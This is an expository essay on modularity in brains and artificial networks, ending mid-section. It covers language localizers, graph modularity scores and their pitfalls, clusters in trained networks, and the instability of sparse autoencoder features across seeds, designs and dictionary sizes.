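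Real brains differ less neatly, but the problem is serious for language. According to *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network*, a recent paper, the language regions of the frontal and temporal lobes lie close to regions with different functions. Fedorenko and Kanwisher argue that researchers long disagreed about whether any region is specific to language partly because they relied almost entirely on group averages.

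Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues locate the language regions in each person individually. They usually compare brain activity while the person reads sentences with activity while the person reads lists of non-words. This contrast picks out a set of regions, mainly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that they call the language network. In 2011 they tested these regions with arithmetic, music, memory and other tasks, and found that most of the regions responded little or not at all. Researchers have since used the same kind of contrast to pick out units in language models.

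Broca's area, which was active when J.B. judged rhymes, is a large stretch of the frontal lobe. If it contains a language region next to a region that helps with many difficult tasks, older findings about "Broca's area" could concern either one.

The evidence for a specialised language network is good, because the later tasks could easily have activated it, which would have counted against specialisation. But the evidence concerns the voxels whose response to sentences most exceeded their response to non-words, and nearby tissue may be less specialised. This contrast also removes any activity common to reading both, such as that from recognising letters. And because sentences have both grammar and meaning while lists of non-words have neither, the contrast cannot show whether the network contains separate modules for each.

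### Regions that serve many tasks

Michael Anderson argues in *After Phrenology* (2014) that most brain regions contribute to many kinds of task. In his account, which he calls neural reuse, existing circuits take on new jobs while keeping their old ones as a species evolves or a person learns, and abilities differ mainly in which regions work together. His evidence comes largely from pooling many imaging experiments and counting the kinds of task in which each region is active.

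Writing is far too recent for natural selection to have produced a brain region for reading, yet skilled readers have a region that responds selectively to text. Learning must have recruited tissue that once did something else. A region can therefore be specialised for a task without having evolved for it, so the selectivity of the face area is weak evidence that the area is innate.

The main reply to Anderson is that pooled analyses may be too coarse to separate neighbouring regions. They often use the coordinates of peak activity on a standard brain, and many of those peaks come from group averages. If language and arithmetic activate neighbouring patches in each person, the pooled results can show both at the same coordinates. Counting how many tasks activate that location would then exaggerate reuse, for the same reason that averaging hid the two patches in the earlier example.

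Parts of the frontal and parietal lobes respond to many demanding tasks even when researchers locate them in each person separately, and supporters of localizers accept this. Poor resolution therefore does not explain all of the overlap, and the brain seems to contain both specialised and general regions. Finding a face area and a language network does not show that the rest of the brain is divided in the same way.

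Overlap is also compatible with modules that each perform one operation. A region might compare two items whether they are words or shapes, much as a computer chip uses the same adder in different games. iCog's *functional localisation* questions the assumption that researchers have located a function only when each area has one function and each function has one area. An area's function might instead depend on what the rest of the brain is doing. This idea is reasonable but needs a limit, because a theorist who can assign an area a new function in every context can explain any scan.

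To show that one region serves two tasks, researchers need to find overlapping responses within the same person, not just on a brain map averaged across people. The overlap should preferably be in the same cells, and disturbing that tissue should affect both tasks. Even then, the two tasks might need the tissue for different reasons.

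## Dividing brain and artificial networks into clusters

Localizers show which parts of the brain respond to a task. Another approach starts with how the parts are connected. If some parts have many connections to one another and few to the rest, they might form a module, like the cubicles of one room in Simon's building. To look for such groups, a researcher first represents the brain or an artificial network as a graph, a set of nodes and the links between them.

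### From a network to a graph

A node in a brain graph can be a single cell or a whole region. Colombo describes one study that divided the human cortex into 998 regions of about 1.5 square centimetres each, and another that used 45. This choice limits what the graph can show, because if one node covers both a language region and its general-purpose neighbour, no later calculation can separate them.

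There are also three kinds of link. A structural link is a physical pathway between two regions. A functional link means that activity in the two regions tends to rise and fall together. An effective link means that activity in one region affects activity in the other. If region A sends signals to both B and C, then B and C may have a functional link even if no pathway joins them.

Nearly every pair of regions has some correlation, so a researcher using functional links must either choose which ones to keep or keep them all and give stronger links more weight. Keeping only correlations above 0.5 produces a sparser graph than keeping those above 0.2, and perhaps different clusters.

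Researchers know the connections of an artificial network exactly, but they still have to choose how to define the links between its units. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated each unit as a node and used the size of the weight between two units as the strength of their link. They ignored the weight's sign, so a connection that excites a unit counted the same as one that suppresses it. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, also tried linking units whose activations were correlated.

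### The modularity score

Network scientists often call a densely linked group of nodes a module. "Cluster" is a safer word because it leaves open whether the group has a particular function.

A popular way to find clusters is to score different divisions of the graph and search for the one with the highest score. The usual score, Q, comes from Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan. It is the share of links that fall inside clusters, minus the share expected by chance given how many links each node has:

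Q = Σ [l/L − (d/2L)²].

Here L is the number of links in the graph, l is the number inside a cluster, and d is the number of link ends attached to that cluster's nodes. The sum runs over all clusters. Each link has two ends, so the graph has 2L ends, and d of them belong to the cluster. If the ends were paired at random, both ends of a link would fall in that cluster with probability about (d/2L)².

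Take two triangles joined by one link. The graph has seven links, three of them inside each triangle, and each triangle has seven of the 14 link ends. If each triangle is a cluster,

Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) ≈ 0.36.

Moving one end of the joining link into the other triangle's cluster lowers Q to 0.12, and putting all six nodes in one cluster gives zero. The division that most people would choose therefore scores higher than either of these. According to *Resolution limit in community detection* (Fortunato and Barthélemy, 2007), a value above 0.3 or 0.4 usually counts as a clear sign of clusters, but it means little unless we know how high a random graph of the same size would score.

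### Random graphs with high scores

Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, showed how high Q can be in a random graph. In one example, each pair of 200 nodes has a 2 per cent chance of a link, which gives about 400 links in all. If the nodes are divided at random into seven equal clusters, each cluster will contain about eight links. But there are so many ways to divide 200 nodes that a search typically finds a division with about 36 links in each cluster. About 63 per cent of the links then fall inside clusters, compared with the 14 per cent expected by chance, so Q is about 0.49. This is higher than the score of the two triangles, although the graph has no clusters built into it.

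As in circular analysis of brain scans, the search for clusters picks out noise that happens to raise the score. Researchers can account for this with a null control. They generate many random graphs in which each node keeps its number of links, run the same search on them, and check whether the real graph scores higher.

Even a graph that passes this test may have no separate parts. Guimerà and colleagues also derived scores for regular grids, in which each node has links only to its nearest neighbours. Their formulas give about 0.81 for a square grid of 1,000 nodes and about 0.59 for a random graph with as many links. The grid scores much higher even though it looks the same everywhere, and shifting its cluster borders one step sideways would barely lower the score. If brain regions connect mostly to their neighbours, a better null control would be a graph without clusters that has the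 same bias toward short links.

### Small clusters that disappear in large graphs

The search can also miss obvious clusters. Fortunato and Barthélemy imagine 30 groups of five nodes arranged in a ring. Each node is linked to the other four in its group, and a single link joins each group to the next. Treating each group as a cluster gives a Q of 0.876, but merging neighbouring groups in pairs gives 0.888, so the search would return 15 clusters instead of 30.

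This happens because Q compares the number of links between two groups with the number expected by chance. Each group has 22 link ends and the ring has 330 links, so the expected number of links between two groups is 22 × 22/660, or about 0.73. Two neighboring groups share one link, which is more than expected, so merging them raises Q. In a ring of 20 groups, the expected number is 1.1, so the search keeps the groups separate. Whether two groups count as one cluster can therefore depend on how many other groups the graph contains. In general, the search may merge two clusters if each has fewer than about √(L/2) internal links, and it may merge larger clusters if they share many links.

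One response is to search at several resolutions by multiplying the share expected by chance by an adjustable number. With a multiplier of 1.5, the expected number of links between neighbouring groups in the large ring rises to 1.1, and the search finds all 30 groups. However, Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues point out in *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach* that no principle is known for choosing the multiplier. A value that separates small clusters may also break up large ones. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (2011) concludes that in realistic graphs it seems basically impossible to avoid both merging small clusters and splitting large ones.

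Using several resolutions is still worthwhile, because a cluster that appears across a wide range of them is less likely to depend on one setting. But a cluster that appears at only some resolutions isn't necessarily an artifact. Many networks have smaller clusters within larger ones, so there is no single correct way to divide them.

### Many divisions with nearly the same score

Suppose a graph has 20 equal groups with few links between them, and Q is highest when each group is a separate cluster. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009) show in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* that merging two of these groups lowers Q by at most 0.005. If the groups form a chain, each of the 19 links between them can be cut or left, which gives 2¹⁹ (524,288) divisions. Other arrangements give more. A program can easily find a division with a high score, but it has little chance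 of finding the best one, and there is little reason to prefer the best one to the others.

These divisions can differ in important ways. Good and colleagues collected many high-scoring divisions of a 482-node network of chemical reactions in the bacterium *Treponema pallidum*. Almost half of the disagreement between the divisions concerned which nodes belonged to the two largest clusters. Running the program only once would not have shown this disagreement.

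Repeated runs from different starting points reveal the problem and can partly solve it. In a ring like Fortunato and Barthélemy's, the high-scoring divisions group the five-node sets differently but rarely split one. A researcher can therefore recover the original sets by pooling many runs and looking for nodes that stay together, although the exact division she reports is still a choice about how to describe the network.

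Agreement between runs is weaker evidence if they all use the same program, because that program may search only some of the good divisions. In the bacterium's network, average cluster density varied less than half as much across the divisions produced by a popular fast method as across those from a broader search. Good and colleagues also warn against comparing Q between networks of different sizes, because Q tends to rise with the number of nodes.

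### From clusters of links to mental functions

Colombo proposes that researchers stop arguing about Fodor's marks of modularity and define modules as clusters in brain graphs. Fodor's notion of encapsulation is vague about how much outside information a module can use, and evolutionary psychologists have to guess which problems human ancestors faced. By contrast, researchers build a graph from measurements of the brain, and a score such as Q gives an exact standard for how dense the links within clusters must be.

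Some studies of brain networks broadly agree on the clusters they find. Two studies, one with 998 brain regions and one with 45, each found six clusters based on structural links. In the second study, the clusters lay in areas associated with hearing and language, planning, movement and touch, vision, and memory. Studies of functional links in people at rest found similar clusters, with smaller ones inside them.

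The agreement suggests that the brain's links are not arranged at random, and that some large divisions do not depend on a single method. Both structural studies found six clusters, but that match is less impressive because the number can change with the resolution and the choice of nodes. Q makes the definition exact but not necessarily correct, since it gives an equally exact score to a grid with no natural borders.

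A larger problem is that researchers cannot tell what a cluster does from its links alone. They could associate the clusters with hearing or memory only because earlier studies had examined those areas using tasks and people with brain damage. Regions that do very different jobs might have many links because each uses the other's output. Functional links can also change with the task, so a cluster found in a resting brain may not persist when the person starts to read.

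Colombo partly accepts this, saying that how modular the brain is in his sense is a different question from how functionally differentiated it is. He cites Clark Barrett's suggestion that a larger brain might develop more clusters just because of its size, without any new specialisation. But the original dispute was about parts of the mind that do particular jobs. If clusters need not have separate jobs, finding them does not settle that dispute, although it does show researchers where to look for such parts.

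Colombo also cites a 2012 study in which Adam Hampshire and colleagues tried to connect brain networks to abilities. They found separate networks for reasoning, short-term memory and verbal processing, and argued from this that intelligence is not a single ability. The brain data make the study more informative than test scores alone. However, the researchers identified the networks by factor analysis, so their argument still needs evidence that no other rotation of the factors would fit equally well.

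### Clusters in trained networks

In an artificial network, researchers can find the clusters and then silence each one to see what it does. Filan and colleagues did the first step, using a score called the normalised cut instead of Q. It is calculated by taking the fraction of each cluster's link ends that belong to links leading outside the cluster, then adding up these fractions. A lower value means clearer clusters. For the two triangles, the score is 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29. Filan and colleagues divided each network into 12 clusters, so the highest possible value was 12. Small untrained networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4.

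Training usually lowered the score, but this could happen just because a few weights became very large. As a control, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer 50 or 100 times, which kept the same weights but destroyed their arrangement, and scored the results. Large networks trained to recognise photographs had clearer clusters than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled versions. Smaller networks gave mixed results that depended on the training method. For instance, randomly switching off units during training led to clearer clusters in simple networks, but many medium-sized image networks did no better than their shuffled versions.

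In some experiments, the researchers pruned the networks by removing most of the weakest connections. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) tested whether the clusters depended only on which connections remained by comparing pruned networks with copies that had the same connections but shuffled weights. The original pruned networks had clearer clusters, so the clusters also depended on the strengths of the connections.

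Filan and colleagues also tested whether clusters come from separate computations by training networks on pictures of two digits side by side. In one version the digits were unrelated and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it could usefully process the two halves separately. In the other, both halves showed the same digit. When each network was compared with shuffled versions of itself, those trained on unrelated digits had clearer clusters than those trained on matching digits, as one would expect if separate computations produce separate clusters, but their raw scores were no better.

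Hod and colleagues then silenced the clusters, one layer at a time. They compared each cluster with 19 random groups of units of the same size from the same layer. More clusters than chance would predict were unusually important to the network's accuracy, yet a typical cluster was often no more important than a random group. Under all four methods of finding clusters, the clusters were on average less important than random groups in a network trained on small photographs, but more important in a larger network.

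The clusters' functions did not match everyday categories such as cats or lorries, much as Jonas and Kording found no transistor dedicated to Donkey Kong. A single image could often excite a whole cluster more strongly than a random group, which suggests that the cluster's units respond to related visual features. But silencing a cluster rarely affected recognition of particular kinds of object more than silencing a random group did. Hod and colleagues recommend using their method to choose which groups to study, since it does not reveal what a group does.

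### Modules that no single unit belongs to

Some recent work tries to create modules during training. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) trained networks to separate two mixed signals while reducing the information shared between two groups of units. These networks averaged 0.173 on a measure of how far each group served only one output, compared with 0.021 for networks trained without reducing the shared information. The result varied widely between runs. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) warns that separate parts built into a network will not necessarily take on meaningful roles, and proposes making the parts compete for inputs.

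*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that modules arise in language models even without such pressure. It cites a 2022 study in which networks trained to recognise both faces and objects developed a separate subnetwork for each. Brains might specialise to save energy, but these networks had no energy constraint, so the need to perform the tasks well can apparently be enough to produce specialisation.

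All these studies divide a network into groups of units. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) argues that this can hide modules. Suppose a network has two units, with activations u and v, and performs two tasks, one that depends on u + v and another that depends on u − v. Silencing either unit harms both tasks. But if a researcher removes the sum and keeps the difference, only the first task fails, and removing the difference affects only the second. The network therefore has two modules, but both are spread across the same two units.

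Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 11 tasks and looked for a double dissociation between two of them: responding in the direction opposite a stimulus, and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. They measured the dissociation with an index that is zero when there is no dissociation. Each network used either softplus or tanh to turn a unit's summed input into its activation.

| What the researchers removed | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
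|---|---|---|
| Groups of single units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions found by a more flexible linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Anyone who examined only single units would have concluded that the tanh networks had no modules for these tasks. Researchers could not choose between Ashby and Bamber's two descriptions from test scores alone, but they can use ablation to choose between single units and combinations of units, because different tasks should fail in each case.

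A search through all possible rotations has many more chances to find a separation than a search through groups of units, so it needs a stricter null control. Saha and colleagues tested the directions on held-out data. They also report control experiments with image networks and conclude that the method does not create the separation. The most informative control would use two tasks that require the same computation. A sound method should find little separation between them.

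Their evidence from larger networks is less direct. They found separate sets of directions for content and artistic style in one image network, and for grammar and meaning in language models. To test these, they checked which images or sentences were closest together along each set of directions, but they didn't remove a set to see what the network could no longer do.

If brains contain modules of this kind, several methods of looking for them will fail. A stroke destroys cells, so it would impair performance on both tasks, and a scan would show the same voxels responding to both. Scans of the human language network have found no reliable separation between grammar and meaning in individual voxels, but the two could still be separate in the pattern of activity across voxels.

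## How sparse autoencoder results vary with the tool's settings

Saha and colleagues knew which two tasks they wanted to separate and searched for directions that would do it. Researchers who study a large language model usually don't know in advance what it represents, and hope to find out from its activations. Their most popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds the activations from a few active entries in a large learned dictionary. But retraining it with a different random seed or a larger dictionary gives partly different entries.

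### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Many of its units, or neurons, respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap a little.

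Suppose a network has two neurons and represents three features by the activations (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). These directions are 120 degrees apart. The first neuron's activation changes with all three features, so it doesn't stand for any single one. But a researcher who knows the directions can still identify the features. For each direction, she multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in the direction and adds the products. If only the first feature is present, she gets 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and if she treats negative values as "absent" she is right about all three. If all three features are present, their directions cancel out and she gets zero for each. Superposition, which means representing more features than there are neurons, therefore works only if few features are present at once.

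### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A sparse autoencoder is meant to find such directions when nobody knows them. Its encoder takes the network's activations, x, and computes a strength for every dictionary entry. Its decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x:

f = σ(Wₑx + bₑ) and x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

Here f is the list of strengths, the two Ws are tables of weights, the two bs are constants, and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_d is the direction of one entry. Training adjusts all these numbers to lower the loss,

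loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ),

averaged over millions of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. Without it, as Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026) explain in *PHYSSAE*, the encoder could set every strength to zero. The second term is a sparsity penalty that pushes most strengths to zero, and λ controls how hard it pushes. Researchers also fix the length of every direction at one. Otherwise, training could double the directions and halve the strengths, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

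The penalty also shrinks strengths that should stay as they are. If an entry should have a strength of 1, the loss from giving it a strength of z is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest when z is 1 − λ/2. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage. TopK needs no penalty because it keeps only the k largest strengths for each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK does the same across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active entries than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry and sets any strength below it to zero. It still has a penalty, but the penalty depends on how many entries are active, not on how strong they are.

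### When several dictionaries fit equally well

Different dictionaries can achieve the same low loss. Suppose the activations are spread evenly around a circle centred on zero. Three entries 120 degrees apart can rebuild any point on the circle from the two nearest entries. Rotating all three by 60 degrees gives a second dictionary that rebuilds the circle equally well, with the same average penalty, because rotation doesn't change how the activations are distributed. Two training runs could return these two dictionaries, which cover the same plane even though every entry is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart. The same rotation problem occurs in factor analysis.

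Whether a dictionary is identifiable depends on the shape of the data as well as on the tool. Sparsity can make it identifiable if the activations cluster. For example, if every point lies one unit from the origin in one of three evenly spaced directions in a plane, a dictionary with an entry in each direction can rebuild any point from a single entry with a strength of 1. If the dictionary were rotated by 60 degrees, each point would need two entries with a strength of 1 each, which would double the sparsity penalty.

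### The entry that misses "elephant"

Sparsity can also favour the wrong dictionary. *looking for feature absorption automatically*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the word "elephant" as a test case. Suppose a network has one direction for words that start with E and another, at right angles to it, for elephants. On "egg" only the first is present, and on "elephant" both are. Two dictionaries can rebuild both words perfectly:

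| Dictionary | Active on "egg" | Active on "elephant" | Penalty on "elephant" (× λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate entries | "starts with E" (1) | "starts with E" (1) and "elephant" (1) | 2 |
| One merged entry | "starts with E" (1) | "elephant, starts with E" (1.41) | 1.41 |

The merged entry has length one and points halfway between the two directions, so it needs a strength of √2. The encoder can keep the other entry inactive on "elephant" just by subtracting the elephant signal from the first-letter signal, which gives 1 − 1 = 0. The second dictionary therefore has a lower loss. Merging helps a TopK tool for a similar reason, since one active entry replaces two.

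Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this effect "feature absorption". They first produced it in a system whose structure they knew, with four features in a 50-dimensional space. When the features appeared independently, a sparse autoencoder with four entries found all of them. When the second feature appeared only together with the first, the entry for the first stopped firing whenever the second was present, and the entry for the second pointed towards the sum of both. The other two features were unaffected.

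Chanin and colleagues then looked at Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One entry fired on most tokens that start with S but not on "short". An entry for variants of that word fired there instead. They had trained a simple classifier on labelled words to find the model's own "starts with S" direction. The "short" entry overlapped with this direction only about a fifth as much as the main entry did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of first-letter information. They found absorption in every sparse autoencoder they tested on language models, including hundreds of public ones.

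Absorption is a clear case of an artifact. In the example, the network represents the first letters of "elephant" and "egg" in the same way, and the exception for "elephant" exists only in the dictionary. As a result, someone who used an entry to detect, say, deceptive behaviour might miss the cases that a more specific entry had absorbed.

The absorption rate depends heavily on the settings. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) counts a token as absorbed if a classifier can identify its first letter, none of the entries for that letter fires, and another entry supplies at least 40 per cent of the letter's signal. In TopK dictionaries with about 65,000 entries, the rate was 22 to 32 per cent with 20 to 40 entries active at a time, and never above 2.4 per cent with 160 or more. But Chanin and colleagues found that when more entries were active,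 the first-letter entries tended to fire on more of the wrong words as well as more of the right ones.

Too few entries cause a different error. *Feature Hedging* (2025) gives a sparse autoencoder one entry for two features, where the second appears only when the first does. The entry then points mostly towards the first feature but partly towards the second, because this lowers the reconstruction error. A higher sparsity penalty does not help, since pointing partly towards the second feature never makes the entry fire more often.

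Neither error explains every entry that fails to fire. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) studies entries that stop firing when an adjective makes a prompt more specific. A design meant to reduce absorption shows broadly the same pattern as the other designs, which suggests that absorption does not fully explain it.

### Larger dictionaries

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain a network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit divides into smaller ones. They compared eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries, for the small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

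To compare dictionaries of two sizes, Leask and colleagues added entries from the larger one to the smaller one. If an added entry lowers the reconstruction error, it contains information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it raises the error, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Trying every combination would take too long, so they used a shortcut based on the cosine of the angle between two entries' directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Added entries usually lowered the error if their highest cosine with any entry in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

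Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had cosine similarities to it of only about 0.3. When this entry was active, the smallest dictionary's average error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the rise in the dictionary that contained the entry. The smallest dictionary had therefore failed to capture something in the activations.

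Other entries in larger dictionaries divide up what a smaller dictionary already covers. An entry for words that start with L, for example, may split into one for capital L and one for small l. Both versions describe something real, so the difference is a choice of description, like counting rooms or cubicles in Simon's building.

But larger dictionaries can also merge separate features into one entry. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary with six entries can describe each picture with two of them, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine entries can have one for every combination, so each picture needs only one. The larger dictionary is sparser, although the network does not represent "blue square" as a unit.

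To test whether this happens, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary's 49,152 entries. The second autoencoder had 2,304 entries and used about four to rebuild each direction. An entry for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, another language model picked the original entry from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

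This shows that many entries overlap meaningfully with more general ones. It is weaker evidence that the network builds "Einstein" from these parts. The second autoencoder, like the first, is trained to produce sparse descriptions, and it explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the parts may leave out much of "Einstein". Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing an autoencoder size to suit the task.

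### The same data with a different seed

Agreeing on a dictionary size would not make sparse autoencoder results consistent, because they also depend on the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders that differed only in their seed. Each had 32,768 dictionary entries and was trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order.

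The entries have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose matched the entries in the two dictionaries one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner both times and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Only 42 per cent of entries were shared by this test, and 30 per cent for a much larger model, Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 entries.

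Some of the unshared entries made sense. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description predicted quite accurately where the entry would fire. The entry matched to it in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine sparse autoencoders on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the entries in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Anyone who trains only one will therefore miss some entries that make sense.

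Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active entries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not count as a complete list of the features the model uses. That conclusion is reasonable, but two runs cannot show whether an unmatched entry rarely appears across runs or just failed to appear once. The lack of a match also doesn't show whether the second dictionary misses that part of the activations or divides it differently.

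### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK sparse autoencoders on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. Each autoencoder had 16,384 entries, with 64 active at a time. All 96 were trained on activations from the same billion tokens in the same order, so the runs differed only in their starting weights.

They took one run as the anchor and looked for each of its entries in the other 95. An entry reappeared in a run if some entry there had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. If it did so in X runs, they estimated its chance of reappearing as

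p = X/95.

A match at this level is very unlikely to occur by chance. In the 768-dimensional activation space, the nearest of 16,384 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.14. The matching allowed two entries to share a partner, but requiring separate partners gave almost the same result.

The average value of p was about 0.75. Many entries reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few were near the middle. Gerasimov and colleagues call an entry stable if p is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. By this standard, 52.2 per cent were stable and 9.8 per cent unstable. (Another table in the paper gives 44.7 and 8.0 per cent for the same layer and dictionary size.)

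An average p of 0.75 means that about three quarters of the entries in one run should have a match in another. This is far above Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent, but the two figures are not directly comparable because they studied a different model and a larger dictionary, and required the encoder to match as well as the decoder.

Next, Gerasimov and colleagues silenced some of the entries and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. They silenced four unstable entries for every stable one, because unstable entries fired on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44 per cent. The unstable group should have fired more often in total, but silencing it made little difference. Silencing the stable group did much more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the real activations. Most of what the dictionary contributes therefore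 comes from entries that recur.

Stable and unstable entries also seem to respond to different things. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe when each entry fires. The descriptions of unstable entries were often about spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor". The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of them, compared with 11.3 per cent of the descriptions of stable entries. Stable entries more often responded to phrases, such as "no longer", or to related meanings. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 correctly identified an entry's group 88 per cent of the time.

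### Unstable entries in a shared space

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable entries in a run recurred as a group in other runs, which suggests that they may not just be random failures of training. Their directions were concentrated in a smaller part of the space than those of an equally large group of stable entries, with an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for the stable group. The main directions of the unstable group in one run also gave a good approximation of the unstable group in another.

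That overlap is only moderate evidence on its own, because a subspace with 60 per cent of the dimensions would capture about 60 per cent of a random set of directions. In a more convincing test, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise unstable entries from their directions in one run, then applied it to another. It did almost as well on the second run as on the first. Unstable entries therefore tend to lie in the same region each time, even though the individual entries differ.

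To find out how this could happen, they built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each example was the sum of eight features. Sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds found the 80 almost perfectly every time, but entries for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. As a group, those entries still overlapped between runs more than expected by chance.

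This resembles the circle, where the plane stays the same and the entries turn within it. But at least some of the learned entries must have pointed partly out of the plane. Directions in a plane match under the 0.7 rule if they are within about 46 degrees of each other, so most entries that lay exactly in the plane would have had a match.

The artificial data also show that unstable entries can have a correct version. The plane contained exactly 20 features, but the sparse autoencoders failed to single them out. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered them by taking examples with one active unstable entry, subtracting everything that the other entries explained, and looking for clusters in what was left. This worked only because they knew how many features to look for, and they do not offer it as a practical method. Still, the data contained more information about the features, even though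 the sparse autoencoder's loss was not enough to identify them.

### Artifact or choice of description

These results suggest that many unstable entries are choices of description, with each run dividing much the same region of real activity in a different way. It would be a mistake to treat any one of these entries as a part of the network, or to dismiss the whole region as noise. Gerasimov and colleagues note that they have shown only how instability can arise, and that some unstable entries in real models may have other causes.

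An entry that recurs in every run can still be an artifact if the tool makes the same error every time. The merged entry for "elephant" has a lower loss than two separate entries whatever the seed, so it could well be among the most stable entries in the dictionary. Comparing seeds can reveal results that depend on chance in training, but not a bias that all the runs share.

The results also depend on the matching threshold. If two directions have a cosine of 0.7, only 49 per cent of the squared length of one lies along the other. On the even circle, two dictionaries of three entries may fail to match at all. Two dictionaries of four evenly spaced entries will always match, because each entry is within 45 degrees of its nearest counterpart. The rule would then call every entry stable although their positions are arbitrary. Gerasimov and colleagues tried other thresholds and found that a stricter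 one left fewer stable entries and more unstable ones. The ranking of the designs they compared did not change.

The share of unstable entries also varies between models and layers. With 16,384 entries, 21.9 per cent were unstable in layer 4 of GPT-2 but only 3.1 per cent in layer 10. In layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, it was 0.5 per cent. The effect of dictionary size was less consistent than Paulo and Belrose's results suggest. When the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 entries, the unstable share fell from 21.9 to 8.8 per cent in layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6.2 to 46.8 per cent in layer 7 of Pythia. No single figure for stability therefore applies to sparse autoencoders in general. The stable share fell sharply in a GPT-2 with random weights, so the high figure for the trained model reflects something about that model.

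### What each design assumes

The original design, TopK and JumpReLU each suit activations of a certain shape. According to *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), the original design and JumpReLU can separate a concept only if a flat boundary divides the activations that contain it from those that do not. TopK assumes that concepts differ in their angle and that all of them need the same number of dimensions. If one concept needs one entry and another needs five, a tool that always uses three will give the first too many and the second too few. A tool may miss a concept that does not have the shape its design assumes.

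Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on the same layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 entries. Some of the results were these:

| Design | Active entries | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

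HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several numbers of active entries. The original design was by far the most stable but explained the least. Its stability agrees with Paulo and Belrose and with earlier studies that found over 90 per cent of entries shared between seeds. The stable dictionary might be closer to the network's features, or its penalty might push every run towards the same compromise. These figures cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody has a list of GPT-2's true features to compare the dictionaries with.

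More training does not remove the instability. With TopK sparse autoencoders, the share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off, and was still about 8 per cent after ten billion training tokens.

### Concepts that lie on a curve

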